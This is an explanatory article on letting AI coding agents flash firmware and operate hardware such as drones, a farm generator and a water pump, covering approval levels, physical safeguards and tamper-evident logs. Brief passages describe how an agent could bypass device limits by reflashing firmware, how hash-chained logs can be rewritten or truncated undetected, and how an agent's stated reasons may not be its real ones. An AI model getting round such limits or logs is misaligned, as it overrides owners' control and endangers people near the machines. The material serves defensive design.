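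The drone needs a continuous radio connection, which people normally manage through an interactive program. Agents can't use such programs, so the developer split the tool in two. One part runs in the background and keeps the connection open, and the agent sends it one command at a time.

In the published example, Claude Code added a value that shows the drone's free memory, flashed the new firmware and confirmed that the value appeared in a list. Bitcraze says that the agent can mostly write simple functions on the first attempt and usually corrects those that fail, but gives no success rate and describes no specific mistakes.

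The confirmation in the example is fairly weak because a value can appear in the list and still be wrong. A stricter test would reserve a known amount of memory and check that the reported figure fell by that amount.

The tool came out of a "Fun Friday" at Bitcraze, not official development work, although the company expects to use it in some everyday projects. Bitcraze thinks the tool could already help an agent get a new sensor working, but insists that a person should stay involved and that the agent doesn't replace an engineer's judgement.

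*The Tireless Intern* (O'Flynn, 2026) covers using Codex and Claude Code to speed up work on security tools, from generating firmware and web interfaces to testing code for particular hardware. The electronics magazine Circuit Cellar (2026) first printed the article in its July issue, and it went online in October. The title's comparison fits Bitcraze's advice fairly well, since an engineer would normally check an intern's work before relying on it.

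### A generator and a water pump

A command that reports free memory doesn't move anything, but one that spins a drone's propellers can injure someone. Removing the propellers before an unattended test eliminates most of that hazard, though a larger machine may have no part that is as easy to remove.

*Controlling Hardware with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Furze, 2026) describes an Australian farm with solar panels, a battery and a backup diesel generator whose fuel gauge was badly inaccurate. Claude Code built a dashboard that estimates the remaining fuel from the generator's running time and rate of consumption.

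Such an estimate can drift. Suppose the tank starts with 100 litres and the software assumes the generator burns 2 litres an hour, when it really burns 2.5. After 30 hours the dashboard would show 40 litres, but only 25 would be left. The owner can check the tank and correct the figure. The error becomes more serious if an agent uses the estimate to decide when to run the generator.

Furze's dashboard only reads data, although the connection also accepts commands. Before considering sending any, Furze collected data for a few weeks, built a simulator from it and let Claude operate the simulator. The experiment worked. Furze concluded that a chat message from anywhere in the world could start the real generator, but left the real system read-only.

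This decision was sensible because a simulator based on a few weeks of normal running contains little information about faults and can't represent a mechanic working on the engine when a command arrives. The command is the same whether or not anyone is nearby. Furze also hopes that Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, a common way for models to communicate with devices, will make it easier to connect different machines, but a command that the generator interprets correctly can still be dangerous.

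*Animus*, by APUS227, describes firmware that lets an agent read sensors and switch equipment through a $5 ESP32. In one example, the agent waters a plant, and the firmware turns the pump off after five seconds. A limit inside the device can help because it still works when the agent or its computer fails.

An agent could still turn the pump on again every six seconds, so the firmware should also limit the total running time. This limit, like the radio harness's cap on transmit power, offers little protection if the agent can bypass it, such as by flashing new firmware. For a machine that can injure someone, a physical safeguard such as an emergency stop or a lockable power switch is better because no software can change it.

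### How often the agent should ask

An owner can approve every command, approve a class of commands in advance, or let the agent run unattended. The right choice depends mostly on whether the owner can undo the action and whether it could hurt someone. Some actions carry only one of these risks. Setting an eFuse is permanent but usually endangers nobody. A drone's motors stop as soon as the agent sends a command, but they may already have cut somebody's hand.

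| Action | Can the owner undo it? | Physical hazard | Suitable approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a chip's identity or messages | Usually nothing to undo | Very low | None |
| Flashing a cheap board with a working recovery mode | Yes | Low if the board controls nothing dangerous | One approval for the class |
| Flashing the owner's only appliance | Only with a tested backup | Depends on the appliance | Approval of each image |
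| Setting an eFuse | No | Usually low | Approval of the exact command after a rehearsal |
| Starting a motor or generator | The command, but not an injury | High | Approval by a person who can see the machine and stop it |

Approving every command takes a lot of time and attention. At ten seconds each, 200 approvals take about 33 minutes, and someone who has approved 150 harmless commands may not read the next one carefully.

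The request also has to contain the right information, which Spurrier lacked when approving the flash that disabled the sleep monitor's pill. A useful request would identify the board, the hardware version that the image needs, the location of a tested backup and the exact image file. Agentic HIL names each image by a hash of its contents, as Glama describes, so any change to an approved image would change its name.

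Approving a whole class of commands suits repeated work that can be undone by a known method. Molloy uses a settings file to divide commands into those that Claude Code may run freely, those it must ask about and those it must never run. A proposed protocol on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) gives each tool a risk level and leaves control of the hardware to a separate program. *SINT Protocol* describes graduated approval for robot commands. These designs show how such approval could work, but not how many accidents it prevents.

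A class should describe what an action does, because the same command can have very different effects. A command that writes to flash memory can replace either the main program or the bootloader, depending on the address. Permission to flash a board is therefore much broader than permission to replace its main program.

Unattended work makes sense when a mistake does little harm and the agent can recover without help. In *AI code generation* (2026), McDowell, an embedded systems consultant, describes leaving Claude to build, flash and debug firmware for much of the day, with a webcam for checking LEDs, but says this isn't always possible or appropriate. *Using Codex with Hardware In The Loop for Microcontrollers* (tsp, 2026) reports that Codex produced a workable software library when given full access to a bench with one simple board, but describes the task as very easy.

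Even then, an unattended loop can gradually wear out a chip's memory. If the memory lasts for 10,000 erasures and the agent flashes it every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, it could reach that limit in about three and a half days. The harness should count writes and stop well before then.

An agent may not be able to flash some boards unattended. Molloy avoided a cheaper board because someone had to press its reset button twice before each flash. Though a nuisance on a test bench, this would be a useful safeguard on an appliance, because the agent couldn't write anything to it while the owner was away.

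### Records of steps that nobody can repeat

An engineer can usually rerun a test that goes wrong on a development board and watch more closely, but an eFuse can be set only once, and a bricked device may no longer respond to diagnostic commands. The owner of the OpenWrt One router could describe the fatal command only from memory because the log was lost.

A useful record contains every command with its time and result, the hash of each image, readings of the device before and after each change, and the exact request that a person approved. A reviewer can then check whether the agent used the intended file, whether the file suited the chip, and whether a required check ran before the write. The reviewer can also compare the agent's final report with the readings. If somebody kept the image, the reviewer can run it on a spare board or in a simulator.

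The harness should record a command before sending it and add the result afterwards. Otherwise, a power cut during the command could erase the only evidence that it had started. The record should also allow for uncertain results. According to Glama's description, a failed CAN transmission may still have sent the message. Recording this as a simple failure could lead a reviewer to assume that the machine never received the message.

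Agentic HIL protects its record with a chain of SHA-256 hashes. In a typical chain, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the third entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth. But someone who can rewrite the whole file could recalculate every hash, and deleting the last few entries leaves a shorter chain whose hashes still match. Periodically saving the latest hash on another computer would expose both kinds of tampering.

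An intact chain shows that the entries haven't changed, but not that they were correct. One of Molloy's voltage readings looked realistic but was clipped, meaning the signal had gone beyond what the instrument could record. Hashing that reading wouldn't have revealed the error. A hash also can't recreate a file, so the owner has to keep the image and a copy of whatever it replaced.

The record won't include anything nobody measured, such as a loose wire or a brief drop in voltage. It may also omit a button someone pressed by hand or a command the agent sent through another program. The agent's written reasons can help a reviewer, but they may not be the real cause of its choice. Photographs can preserve some details that no command returns. A picture of Spurrier's pill before the flash, for example, would have shown which circuit board it had.
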